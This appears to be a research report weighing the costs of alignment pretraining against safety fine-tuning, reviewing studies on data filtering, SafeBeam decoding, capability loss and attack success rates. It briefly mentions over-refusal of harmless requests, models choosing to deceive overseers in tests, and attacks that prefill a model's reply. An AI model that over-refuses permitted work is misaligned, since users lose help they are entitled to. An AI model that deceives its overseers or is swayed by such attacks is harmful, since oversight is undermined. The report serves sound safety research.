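# Does Alignment Pretraining Lower the Total Cost of Aligning a Language Model?

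## What the alignment tax is and how to count it over a whole training pipeline

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and alignment means getting it to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a poisoning and not deceiving the people it works for. Most developers do the bulk of this work late in training. Alignment pretraining does some of it earlier, by changing the data the model learns from before it is trained as an assistant. Researchers hope that values learned early will hold up better under pressure, and that a model that starts out better aligned will need less correction later. But the total cost may not fall, because the early work also costs money and can itself damage the model's knowledge.

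### From raw text to assistant

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. The model processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), largely from the web, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to predict each next token a little better. Midtraining is a short, late stage of the same next-token training on selected data. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge and will continue any text it is given, but it does not consistently answer or decline questions.

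Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Alignment fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches safe or intended behaviour, as opposed to general usefulness, and it can be a small part. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their supervised fine-tuning data held 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and their preference data held 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. A developer who dropped alignment would still have to pay for the rest of post-training.

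Developers can do safety work at any of these stages, and they tend to spread it across several. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes filters for sexual content in pretraining and separate safety data in post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the pretraining corpus, training one copy of the base model on safety and another on capability, and then training a final model to match both. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that no single failure is decisive.

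Alignment pretraining itself takes five main forms:

- filtering, which removes harmful documents, or text about badly behaved AI, from the corpus;
- rewriting, in which a language model rephrases harmful text so that the facts stay and the harm gets an explanation;
- refusal examples, which are dialogues where someone declines a harmful request and gives a reason;
- safety labels, which are markers or short verdicts placed in the text beside safe or unsafe passages;
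- documents about AI behaviour, usually synthetic (that is, written by another language model), in which AI systems choose well or which explain the principles they should follow.

Developers can combine these forms freely. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used all but the last to build SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and added educational texts on why certain requests are harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) took about a tenth of its web documents and inserted short first-person comments that give an ideal assistant's view of the preceding passage. Filtering requires a classifier to score the whole corpus but adds no text, while rewriting requires a language model to generate a great deal of it.

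### The tax as a difference in scores

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines the tax as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. Alignment pretraining, where it works, is a way to reduce it.

In experiments the tax is nearly always a difference between benchmark scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

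$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for the parameters afterwards, and $\Phi$ for the score on a general test suite $D_{\text{eval}}$. A model that scores 70 before and 67 after has paid three points. If it scores 71 after, the tax is negative. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the loss to interference: the adjustments that make a model safer partly overlap with those that supported its other skills. They are careful to say that badly chosen data, poorly calibrated refusals and the quirks of benchmarks can contribute as well.

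The formula works when alignment happens entirely in fine-tuning. If some of it happens earlier, the formula understates the tax because the "before" model has already lost some performance. Suppose standard pretraining gives a score of 70, alignment pretraining gives 68, and fine-tuning lowers the second model's score to 67. The formula gives a tax of one point, but the developer has given up three. Using a common reference model fixes this. The reference should have the same size and training budget, standard pretraining, and the same general post-training without the safety data. General post-training also changes benchmark scores, so comparing a raw base model with a finished assistant would mix that change with the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from models that could already follow instructions.

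Some definitions of the alignment tax rule out this report's question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the name "safety tax" and defines it as the general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice". Under this definition, pretraining cannot incur the tax and nothing can reduce it to zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, interprets similar literature more cautiously. It calls for measuring safety, fit with preferences and usefulness together, without assuming that usefulness must fall.

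### Leike's three taxes

A benchmark score also leaves out most of what a developer spends. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds of tax. A performance tax is any loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. Leike put the development cost of InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3, at very roughly 5–20% of GPT-3's. His team's first alignment pipeline took about nine months, and later ones took about three because the team could reuse data and code.

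Leike also proposed a way to convert lost performance into a monetary cost. If the aligned model does worse on some task, it can use more computing power on each answer until it matches the unaligned model. If that takes T% more computing power, the tax is T%. For example, the tax is 100% for a model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one. Leike gives a figure of 40% for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, but the correct figure is 30%, because 100 tasks would take 130 attempts (90 × 1 + 10 × 4) instead of 100.

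The conversion has limits, because extra attempts help when someone can tell a good answer from a bad one but do little for a model that has lost a fact altogether. Still, it shows an important difference in costs, since a developer pays for pretraining data once but for lost capability every time someone uses the model.

Leike also argued that most of the development cost of fine-tuning does not depend on model size. That is less true of alignment pretraining. Tice and colleagues made aligned documents about 1% of their training tokens, and training on a fixed share of tokens costs more as the model and the run get bigger.

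### Six entries in the ledger

Taken over the whole life of a model, the total alignment tax has six parts.

Added pretraining cost is everything a developer spends to change the pretraining data, including running classifiers, generating documents, training on extra tokens, and staff time. Alignment fine-tuning cost is everything the developer spends on the safety share of post-training. The two can be very unequal. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, more than the roughly 4 billion tokens in their entire supervised fine-tuning stage.

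Capability lost is Leike's performance tax, measured against the common reference model. Leike also counted refusals of legitimate uses as a performance tax, but over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own entry because a model can maintain its score on a mathematics benchmark and still refuse to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses. *Command A* explains that much safety data presents refusal as the right answer, so a model may refuse too often unless developers also include harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

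The alignment tax also includes restoring a model's safety behaviour after release. Customers and developers continue to train the model, and even benign fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems, can weaken that behaviour. Minder and colleagues restored it in one test by mixing 3,000 safety examples into 60,000 chemistry examples. This is little extra work for someone who controls the later training and has kept the safety data.

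The last entry is the added cost of using the model. SafeLM can run with SafeBeam, a procedure that checks at every step how likely each candidate continuation is to lead to a harmfulness marker and discards the half most likely to do so. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short safety verdict after every hundred words or so of its output. Both methods make each answer somewhat more expensive for as long as the model is in service.

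This count has no separate line for delay. Delay matters mostly because correcting a mistake in pretraining data can mean repeating the whole run, while correcting one in fine-tuning data means redoing a few days' work. This is partly why Tice and colleagues tested adding their documents only in midtraining, where a team can revise them without repeating pretraining.

In a hypothetical case, two developers build models that end up equally safe, one with standard pretraining and one with alignment pretraining. Both have agreed on how to price lost capability and refusals. One unit is 1% of the cost of a standard pretraining run.

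| Entry | Standard pretraining | Alignment pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Added pretraining cost | 0 | 6 |
| Alignment fine-tuning | 4 | 1 |
| Capability lost | 2 | 3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2 | 2 |
| Repair after later fine-tuning | 3 | 1 |
| Added cost in use | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 14 |

Alignment pretraining has cut the fine-tuning cost by three quarters but raised the total cost by three units. A paper that reported only the second row would correctly show a large reduction in fine-tuning but miss the increase in the total.

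The comparison also depends on what happens after the model is trained. The table assumes one round of later fine-tuning. With three rounds, the repair entries become 9 and 3 and the totals become 17 and 16, so alignment pretraining has the lower total. Heavy use makes alignment pretraining less favorable, because the aligned model in this example has a higher alignment tax per answer. A developer who can reuse the same synthetic documents for the next model can divide part of the six units between the two models.

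There is no agreed value for a refused question. Without one, a pipeline is clearly better than another only when it is at least as good in every row and better in some. Otherwise, the result is a list of gains and losses, which developers may reasonably weigh differently.

### Why the models must be equally safe

Any developer can lower the alignment tax by aligning the model less, so a comparison of costs means little unless the models are equally safe. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives this a geometric form. Assume that safety and some capability each correspond to a direction in the model's internal representations, with an angle $\alpha$ between them, and that training can shift those representations by at most a distance $B$. For a given change in capability $\Delta_C$, the largest possible gain in safety is

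$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

At an angle of 120 degrees, a developer who will accept no loss of capability can get about 87% of the greatest possible safety gain. Getting the remaining 13% means losing capability equal to half of $B$. (Young describes an angle of zero as the case of unavoidable trade-off, but in this equation safety and capability rise together at that angle, and the tax appears only above 90 degrees.) Real models may not fit the equation this neatly. Still, if the last bit of safety requires giving up much more capability than the first, an alignment tax is hard to interpret unless the level of safety is reported with it.

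An experiment by Li, Tang and colleagues shows the same pattern. They trained small models on an artificial world of drugs and their effects. With a light filter, which removed only statements identifying which drug causes a given harm, attackers still got harmful answers to 30.6% of requests by writing the first words of the model's reply themselves. A stricter filter removed every mention of a harmful effect. Attacks then almost stopped working, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.46% to 53.89%. Accuracy and attack resistance favor different filters, so both are needed to judge which filter gives more safety for the accuracy lost.

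Equal safety also has to mean equal results on a particular test, and two kinds of test are common. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which the model itself chooses the bad action, such as deceiving its overseers. An intervention can change one rate without changing the other. Minder and colleagues found that adding their comments only in midtraining was enough to make the model resist attacks but did not improve its choices in moral dilemmas.

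Tests can also be too easy to reveal differences between models. After ordinary safety tuning, all of Maini and colleagues' models had attack success rates near zero. After further, benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, the rate nearly quadrupled for the model with standard pretraining but barely changed for the safety-pretrained model. A cost comparison made before that last step would have wrongly treated the models as equally safe.

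### What each kind of study can measure

The simplest design varies pretraining and keeps post-training identical, as Tice and colleagues did with four versions of their model. Any difference between the final models then comes from the pretraining data, apart from chance variation between runs. This design measures the capability lost and the safety gained for a fixed amount of fine-tuning, but it can't measure how much fine-tuning is saved, because that amount never changes. Identical post-training may also favor some base models over others. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, responses to moral dilemmas improved only when the fine-tuning data matched the persona from pretraining, so a different choice of shared fine-tuning data would have changed the comparison between the same base models.

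A two-by-two design, which trains models with and without alignment pretraining and with and without alignment fine-tuning, can show whether the two stages have overlapping effects. Suppose the misalignment rate is 60% with neither stage, 30% with pretraining alone, 20% with fine-tuning alone and 10% with both. Pretraining lowers the rate by 30 percentage points on its own but by only 10 when added to fine-tuning, which suggests overlap. However, it halves the rate in both cases, as would be consistent with independent effects. Papers should report all four rates, because whether the stages seem to substitute for each other can depend on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a proportion.

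Many studies cover only part of the square. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested midtraining on a model the size of its o4-mini but left out safety training because it might strengthen the effect or interfere with it, making the results hard to interpret. This isolates the effect of midtraining well, but leaves open how useful midtraining is to developers who will do safety training anyway, as nearly all do.

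Measuring how much fine-tuning a developer can save requires varying the amount. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) held midtraining at 41 million tokens of documents about the model's intended principles, then fine-tuned on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. Plotting the misalignment rate against the number of examples gives one curve with midtraining and one without, and the horizontal distance between them is the fine-tuning data saved at the same misalignment rate. They estimate that midtraining reduces the fine-tuning data needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of data. This figure covers only fine-tuning, so the 41 million midtraining tokens and the work of writing them must be counted separately.

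Reports on large commercial models have the advantage of realism. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes work on Gemini 3 Flash and includes checks for losses in chat quality and coding. It also reports that midtraining took many weeks of full-time staff work before it gave any positive result, a kind of detail that papers on small models rarely include. But it does not systematically test which parts of the recipe were necessary. Published accounts of finished products are even harder to use. Beam's developers applied a pretraining filter and a separate safety pipeline to the same model but describe no version without the filter, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the model's safety.

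## Measurements of what alignment by fine-tuning alone costs

Alignment pretraining can save at most what alignment fine-tuning costs today, and published estimates of that cost vary widely. In one experiment, ten minutes of safety training halved a model's reasoning scores. In another, a model trained partly for good behaviour did better at science and programming than one trained without that component. Much of the difference comes from the fine-tuning method, so a claimed saving is hard to interpret without knowing which method it is measured against.

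### InstructGPT and the first repairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of an alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on human-written answers and then used reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that people preferred. The reinforcement learning lowered its scores on several standard tests. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model's score on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0 after reinforcement learning. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic over a passage, it fell from 35.3 to 27.8, and on French-to-English translation it fell from 39.9 to 26.6.

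Ouyang and colleagues repaired most of this by continuing to train the model on next-token prediction with its pretraining data during reinforcement learning. Scores returned to 69.9 on SQuAD v2, 33.3 on DROP and 36.8 on translation, and people liked the answers as much as before. The repair was much weaker when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 then scored 27.5 and the repaired model 15.2. Mixing in the old data doubled the training time, but the run still used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

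Safety data can explain little of this loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained mostly on customers' everyday requests, such as drafting and brainstorming, and put helpfulness ahead of refusing harmful requests. They also compared the finished assistant with a base model. Most of the loss they measured therefore came from turning GPT-3 into an assistant.

A later study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used a better baseline. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) first tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary conversations, then measured only what it lost in later training on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Stopping early and penalising large changes to the parameters each reduced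 the forgetting, but also reduced the reward.

The best remedy they found was simply to average the parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before RLHF, $\theta$ the model after it, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. A refined version uses a different $\alpha$ for the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, it raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and also raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Replaying pretraining text, which had worked for InstructGPT, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old text as new. Lin and colleagues point out that this was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

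### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can damage this reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The study trained the model in two separate runs, each with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. One run used DirectRefusal, a dataset that puts a short, fixed thought before each refusal, and the other used SafeChain, which has long reasoning before each answer. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

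| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B plus DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B plus SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model was still almost twice as likely to give a harmful answer as the original Qwen. Results were similar for two other reasoning models. On GPQA alone, DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by just one point, but reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

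Training on eight GPUs took only 10 minutes for DirectRefusal and 15 for SafeChain, so nearly all of the tax was lost capability. A base model that needed only a tenth as many safety examples would have saved the developer a few minutes, but it may or may not have kept more of its reasoning ability.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this kind of pipeline. I would state the conclusion more narrowly if the evidence comes from two small datasets with no ordinary problems mixed in.

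Their definition of harm is also broad. One example of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word, so part of the safety gain may be over-refusal.

Later researchers have looked for fine-tuning methods that reduce the loss of reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including datasets that prompt a model to use what it already knows about safety, and a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes a warm-up on examples of safety reasoning, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on moderately difficult problems.

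### Why the loss occurs

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the gradient measures how quickly the error on the current examples would grow if each parameter increased, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Safety training interferes with other skills because they depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes a refusal more likely can also make a correct translation less likely. Over many steps the model forgets how to translate, because the safety data contain no translations to correct these changes. Mixing in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues did, restores some of that correction.

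The content of the data matters too. If every training example pairs one short thought with a refusal, the model can learn to shorten its reasoning on every task, including mathematics. This is probably why DirectRefusal did much more damage than SafeChain, although both had 1,000 examples. Huang and colleagues also suspect that text resembling a model's own output does less harm. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek-based model was harmed least by it.

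Some of the interference may shrink as models grow. In Young's geometric theory, safety overlaps with some capabilities because they draw on the same information, and making the model larger doesn't remove that overlap. The rest of the interference arises because a model has to fit more features than it has dimensions. This part is roughly $m'/d$, where $m'$ is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 40 such capabilities, it is 4% at 1,000 dimensions and 1% at 4,000. If the theory is right, experiments on small models overstate both the alignment tax on large models and how much alignment pretraining could reduce it. Young reports no experiments that test the theory.

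### Projecting the interference away

Sun and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method, orthogonal gradient projection, that removes interference from each step before the model takes it. It works as follows:

1. Choose a small reference set for each capability worth protecting. Sun and colleagues used one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and found 100 to 200 examples in each to be enough.
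2. Compute the gradient on each reference set, and convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1, u_2, \dots$, dropping any that nearly duplicate another.
3. Compute the safety gradient $g$ and subtract the part of it that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

4. Update the parameters using $\tilde g$ instead of $g$.
5. Recompute the reference directions regularly, since they go out of date as the model changes. Sun and colleagues did so every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 in preference training.

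In a model with only two parameters, if the safety gradient were (3, 4) and the reference direction were (1, 0), the method would subtract (3, 0) and use (0, 4). A small step changes a reference error by approximately the dot product of that error's gradient and the step, which is zero when the two are perpendicular. The guarantee covers only small steps and the chosen reference sets. When Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness alone, the model still lost much of its factual accuracy. The subtraction also removes changes that would have improved a protected skill, so the method is better suited to keeping capabilities than to adding them.

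They tested it on two models, using 10,000 safety examples for supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Averaged over their six general tests, ordinary safety training cost Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 5.1 points, and projection reduced the loss to 1.9. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the loss fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. The average of the four safety tests stayed within a point of ordinary training in both cases, so this is close to a comparison at equal safety. (The paper's headline figure, a rise in "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen, mixes safety with capability and can't show the tax on its own.)

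Projection helped on some tests and hurt on others, which the averages don't show. Ordinary training lowered Qwen's score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9, while training with projection left it at 64.0. But Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was lower with projection (70.6) than without it (72.1). Llama did better on stereotypes with projection but worse on two tests of harmful requests, so a developer who cared mainly about harmful requests would not consider the two Llama models equally safe.

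Projection added less time to supervised fine-tuning than mixing in general data did. Fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes with neither, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. Sun and colleagues also tried averaging parameters, the remedy Lin and colleagues had favoured. On Qwen, averaging recovered most of the lost instruction-following, but resistance to harmful requests on one test dropped from 95.5 to 73.4.

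### Forgetting without safety data

A model would lose some knowledge in post-training even if its developer skipped safety training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by comparing nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training and counting the questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly after. Average scores don't show this loss, because a model that forgets 12 answers in 100 and learns 12 others ends up with the same score.

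They also subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% both times probably got about 6.7% of the answers right by guessing the first time. It would miss a fifth of those on a second try, so guessing accounts for about 1.3 of the 12 forgotten answers.

Instruction tuning generally caused low to moderate forgetting, which Harmon and colleagues define as up to 20%. Models forgot the most about culture and general knowledge, but improved at mathematics. Reasoning training from a base model caused similar forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. Larger models usually forgot less. Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the test's format, as when a model trained on code wrote its answer inside a program.

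Their sample includes s1.1 and LIMO, two of the reasoning models that Huang and colleagues put through safety training. Fine-tuning on a small reasoning dataset had caused little forgetting in these models. Fine-tuning on a similarly small set of refusals then lowered their GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points. The tests and training settings differed, but the comparison suggests that the content of the refusal data caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

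Averaging parameters was again unreliable. For two of the three models Harmon and colleagues tried, mixing in even a little of the starting model made performance worse, possibly because training had moved the parameters too far from their starting values.

### Reinforcement learning for good behaviour

The strongest evidence that alignment training can avoid capability loss comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with synthetic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. A comparison model had the same starting point and computing budget but trained only on standard data. This isolates the effect of the alignment data much better than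 the InstructGPT comparison did.

The model trained on traits did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It also scored higher on tests of capability, so the alignment tax on these measures was negative. It scored 76.2% on GPQA, against 71.5% for the comparison model, and 30.5% against 23.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering. Its small gains in competition mathematics and instruction-following were within the range of chance.

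It's not clear why alignment data would improve programming by seven points. The error bars in the paper reflect variation between test samples, so repeating the training might produce a smaller gap. It is safer to conclude that capability did not fall than that it rose.

Over-refusal rose from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday chat requests. On questions that both models answered, the model trained on traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain the alignment gains.

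Jagadeesh and colleagues then deliberately trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a set of general alignment questions fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.46 for a model that had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. This result is relevant to whether early alignment survives later training, but the trait data may explain only part of the difference, since other reinforcement learning could also have contributed.

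### Refusals in deployed models

Published refusal rates for deployed models are already low. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports how often three of Anthropic's 2025 models refused harmless requests on sensitive topics: 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes over-refusal as very low in the areas it tested in the system card (the safety report issued with a model) for the newer Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It says Opus 5's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and harder borderline requests could produce more refusals.

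Some harmless requests fail because Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate from the model, block them as suspected misuse. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately set a wide margin for blocking cybersecurity requests and expects to block some harmless work as a result. Changing the pretraining data would not by itself unblock those requests.

### The comparison alignment pretraining has to win

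Projection already reduces Qwen's capability loss from 5.1 points to about 2, with roughly an hour of extra training and 4.4 million tokens in the supervised stage. If alignment pretraining achieved the same reduction, it would improve substantially on ordinary fine-tuning but not on projection. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents on a model of similar size, more than a thousand times as many. Their documents targeted the model's own choices rather than its response to harmful requests, so one method can't simply replace the other. Still, a study that claims a lower alignment tax should compare alignment pretraining with fine-tuning that works as well as projection, and a developer who now uses something like DirectRefusal should probably improve their fine-tuning before trying alignment pretraining.

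Alignment pretraining can preserve little extra capability where alignment fine-tuning already leaves it intact. It could help more where developers have to repeat the alignment work. Reasoning training raised the Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, and someone then had to make the model safe again. If alignment from pretraining survived reasoning training, it could reduce the work needed for each such repair, even if it did nothing for the first round of fine-tuning.

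## Experiments that put safety data into pretraining and keep fine-tuning the same

SafeLM offers some evidence about such repairs, although its developers tested it with school mathematics instead of reasoning training. Maini and colleagues pretrained SafeLM and several comparison models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They gave all the models nearly the same safety tuning, then trained them on mathematics problems and measured how much of their safety remained. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was 38.8% with standard pretraining and 23.0% with safety pretraining, or 8.3% when the safety-pretrained model also used the SafeBeam decoding method. Whether SafeLM also refuses more harmless requests is disputed.

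### Building the training data

Maini and colleagues started from the corpus and settings of SmolLM2, an open model of the same size. They scored the corpus's web text for harm from 0 to 5. A page scores 0 if it suits all audiences, 3 if it contains material such as stereotypes or moderate violence, and 5 if it contains hate speech or instructions for illegal acts.

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of pages and used 10,000 of these to train a small classifier. They then ran both the classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over the corpus and kept the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful text than either scorer alone but also produces more false alarms.

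False alarms were a recurring problem. One scorer the team tried gave an article about robotic sunglasses 4 points for supposedly suggesting self-harm. When Li and colleagues later tested a classifier that Maini's team had released, it flagged 41% of the harmless prompts in a collection of safety benchmarks. Some of those prompts were written to look harmful, so the error rate on ordinary web pages was probably lower.

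What happened to a page depended on its score:

- **Score 0.** The page stayed as it was.
- **Scores 1 to 3.** An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the page. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. Other pages became podcasts, textbook chapters or scripts for teachers. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.
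- **Scores 4 and 5.** The page became a refusal dialogue in which the person who declines also suggests an alternative where possible. The team often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations.

They also turned the refusal dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson, and called these articles moral education data. Early rewriting instructions had made models leave out important details, so later instructions required the model to keep every idea and to make each sentence safe even when read alone.

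Finally, they inserted a harmfulness marker at random positions, only in unsafe passages. Marking 5% of positions worked better than marking 3% or 10%.

### Decoding with SafeBeam

A language model usually writes an answer by picking one likely token after another. Beam search instead keeps several partial answers and extends them side by side. SafeBeam is a form of beam search that uses the harmfulness marker as a warning. At each step it works as follows:

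1. Extend each of the $k$ partial answers with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended answer, calculate the probability that the harmfulness marker would come next.
3. Discard the half of the extended answers with the highest probability of a marker.
4. Of the rest, keep the $k$ that the model considers most likely.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and four extended answers have likelihoods of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If their marker probabilities are 0.20, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15, SafeBeam discards the first and last, even though the first was the most likely. It keeps the second and third and extends them again.

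SafeBeam discards half of the candidates on every prompt, even harmless prompts. If a user asks for a cake recipe, every candidate may have a tiny marker probability, but the method still discards the half with the highest probabilities. This could make the recipe worse without improving safety.

The method also takes a lot of computation. To have $k$ candidates left after discarding half, it has to check at least $2k$. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used ten beams ($k = 10$), so it had to evaluate the model at least 20 times for each token, compared with once in ordinary sampling. Many of these evaluations can run in parallel, so answers need not take 20 times as long.

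### Attack success at three points in training

Maini and colleagues measured attack success rates before safety tuning, after it, and after the mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After safety tuning | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After mathematics training | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

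The best-known results compare the first column with the last. The paper reports 44% against 11% for the base models, and the published abstract by Maini and colleagues gives 38.8% against 8.4% after fine-tuning on mathematics. These comparisons combine the effects of the training data and SafeBeam. Safety pretraining with ordinary decoding accounts for about half of the improvement in both cases (15.3 of 32.5 percentage points for the base models, and 15.8 of 30.5 after fine-tuning on mathematics).

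SafeBeam depends partly on pretraining, because the model has to learn what the marker means. Maini and colleagues also tried teaching the marker only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks on that model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model that had seen the marker throughout pretraining. But the 8% figure matches the result for the full SafeLM with SafeBeam, and SafeLM also learned from rewritten pages and refusals, so the timing of the marker may explain only part of the gap.

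The SafeLM base model was safer than the standard one but still needed safety tuning. It completed more than a quarter of harmful prompts with ordinary decoding and about one in nine with SafeBeam, so Maini and colleagues' description of it on their project page as "natively safe before any RLHF" is too strong.

Only the middle row could show a saving on that tuning, and the difference there is 1.6% against 0.7%. Every model received the full amount of safety data, so SafeLM might have needed all of it to reach 0.7%, but a saving is still possible because a tenth might have been enough.

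The fine-tuning also differed slightly between models. Models pretrained with the marker had it in 10% of their fine-tuning examples too, so that they would keep interpreting it correctly. This difference affects the SafeBeam results most.

The models differed clearly only after training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems. The paper's text says the standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled and SafeLM's increased only marginally, but its chart shows much larger changes. The standard model's rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, about 24 times as high, and SafeLM's rose from 0.7% to 23.0% with ordinary decoding. Safety pretraining limited the damage, but most of the benefit of safety tuning was still lost.

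The models ended up at 38.8%, 23.0% and 8.3%, fairly close to their base-model scores of 44.1%, 28.8% and 11.6%. The base-model test used passages to complete instead of requests, so the closeness may be partly a coincidence. But it fits Maini and colleagues' idea that safety tuning changes a model's outer behaviour and leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact. If they are right, pretraining matters because it sets the level a model returns to when its safety tuning wears off.

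### Which changes to the data helped

Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics and the average score on nine general tests.

| Pretraining data | Attack success (%) | General score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
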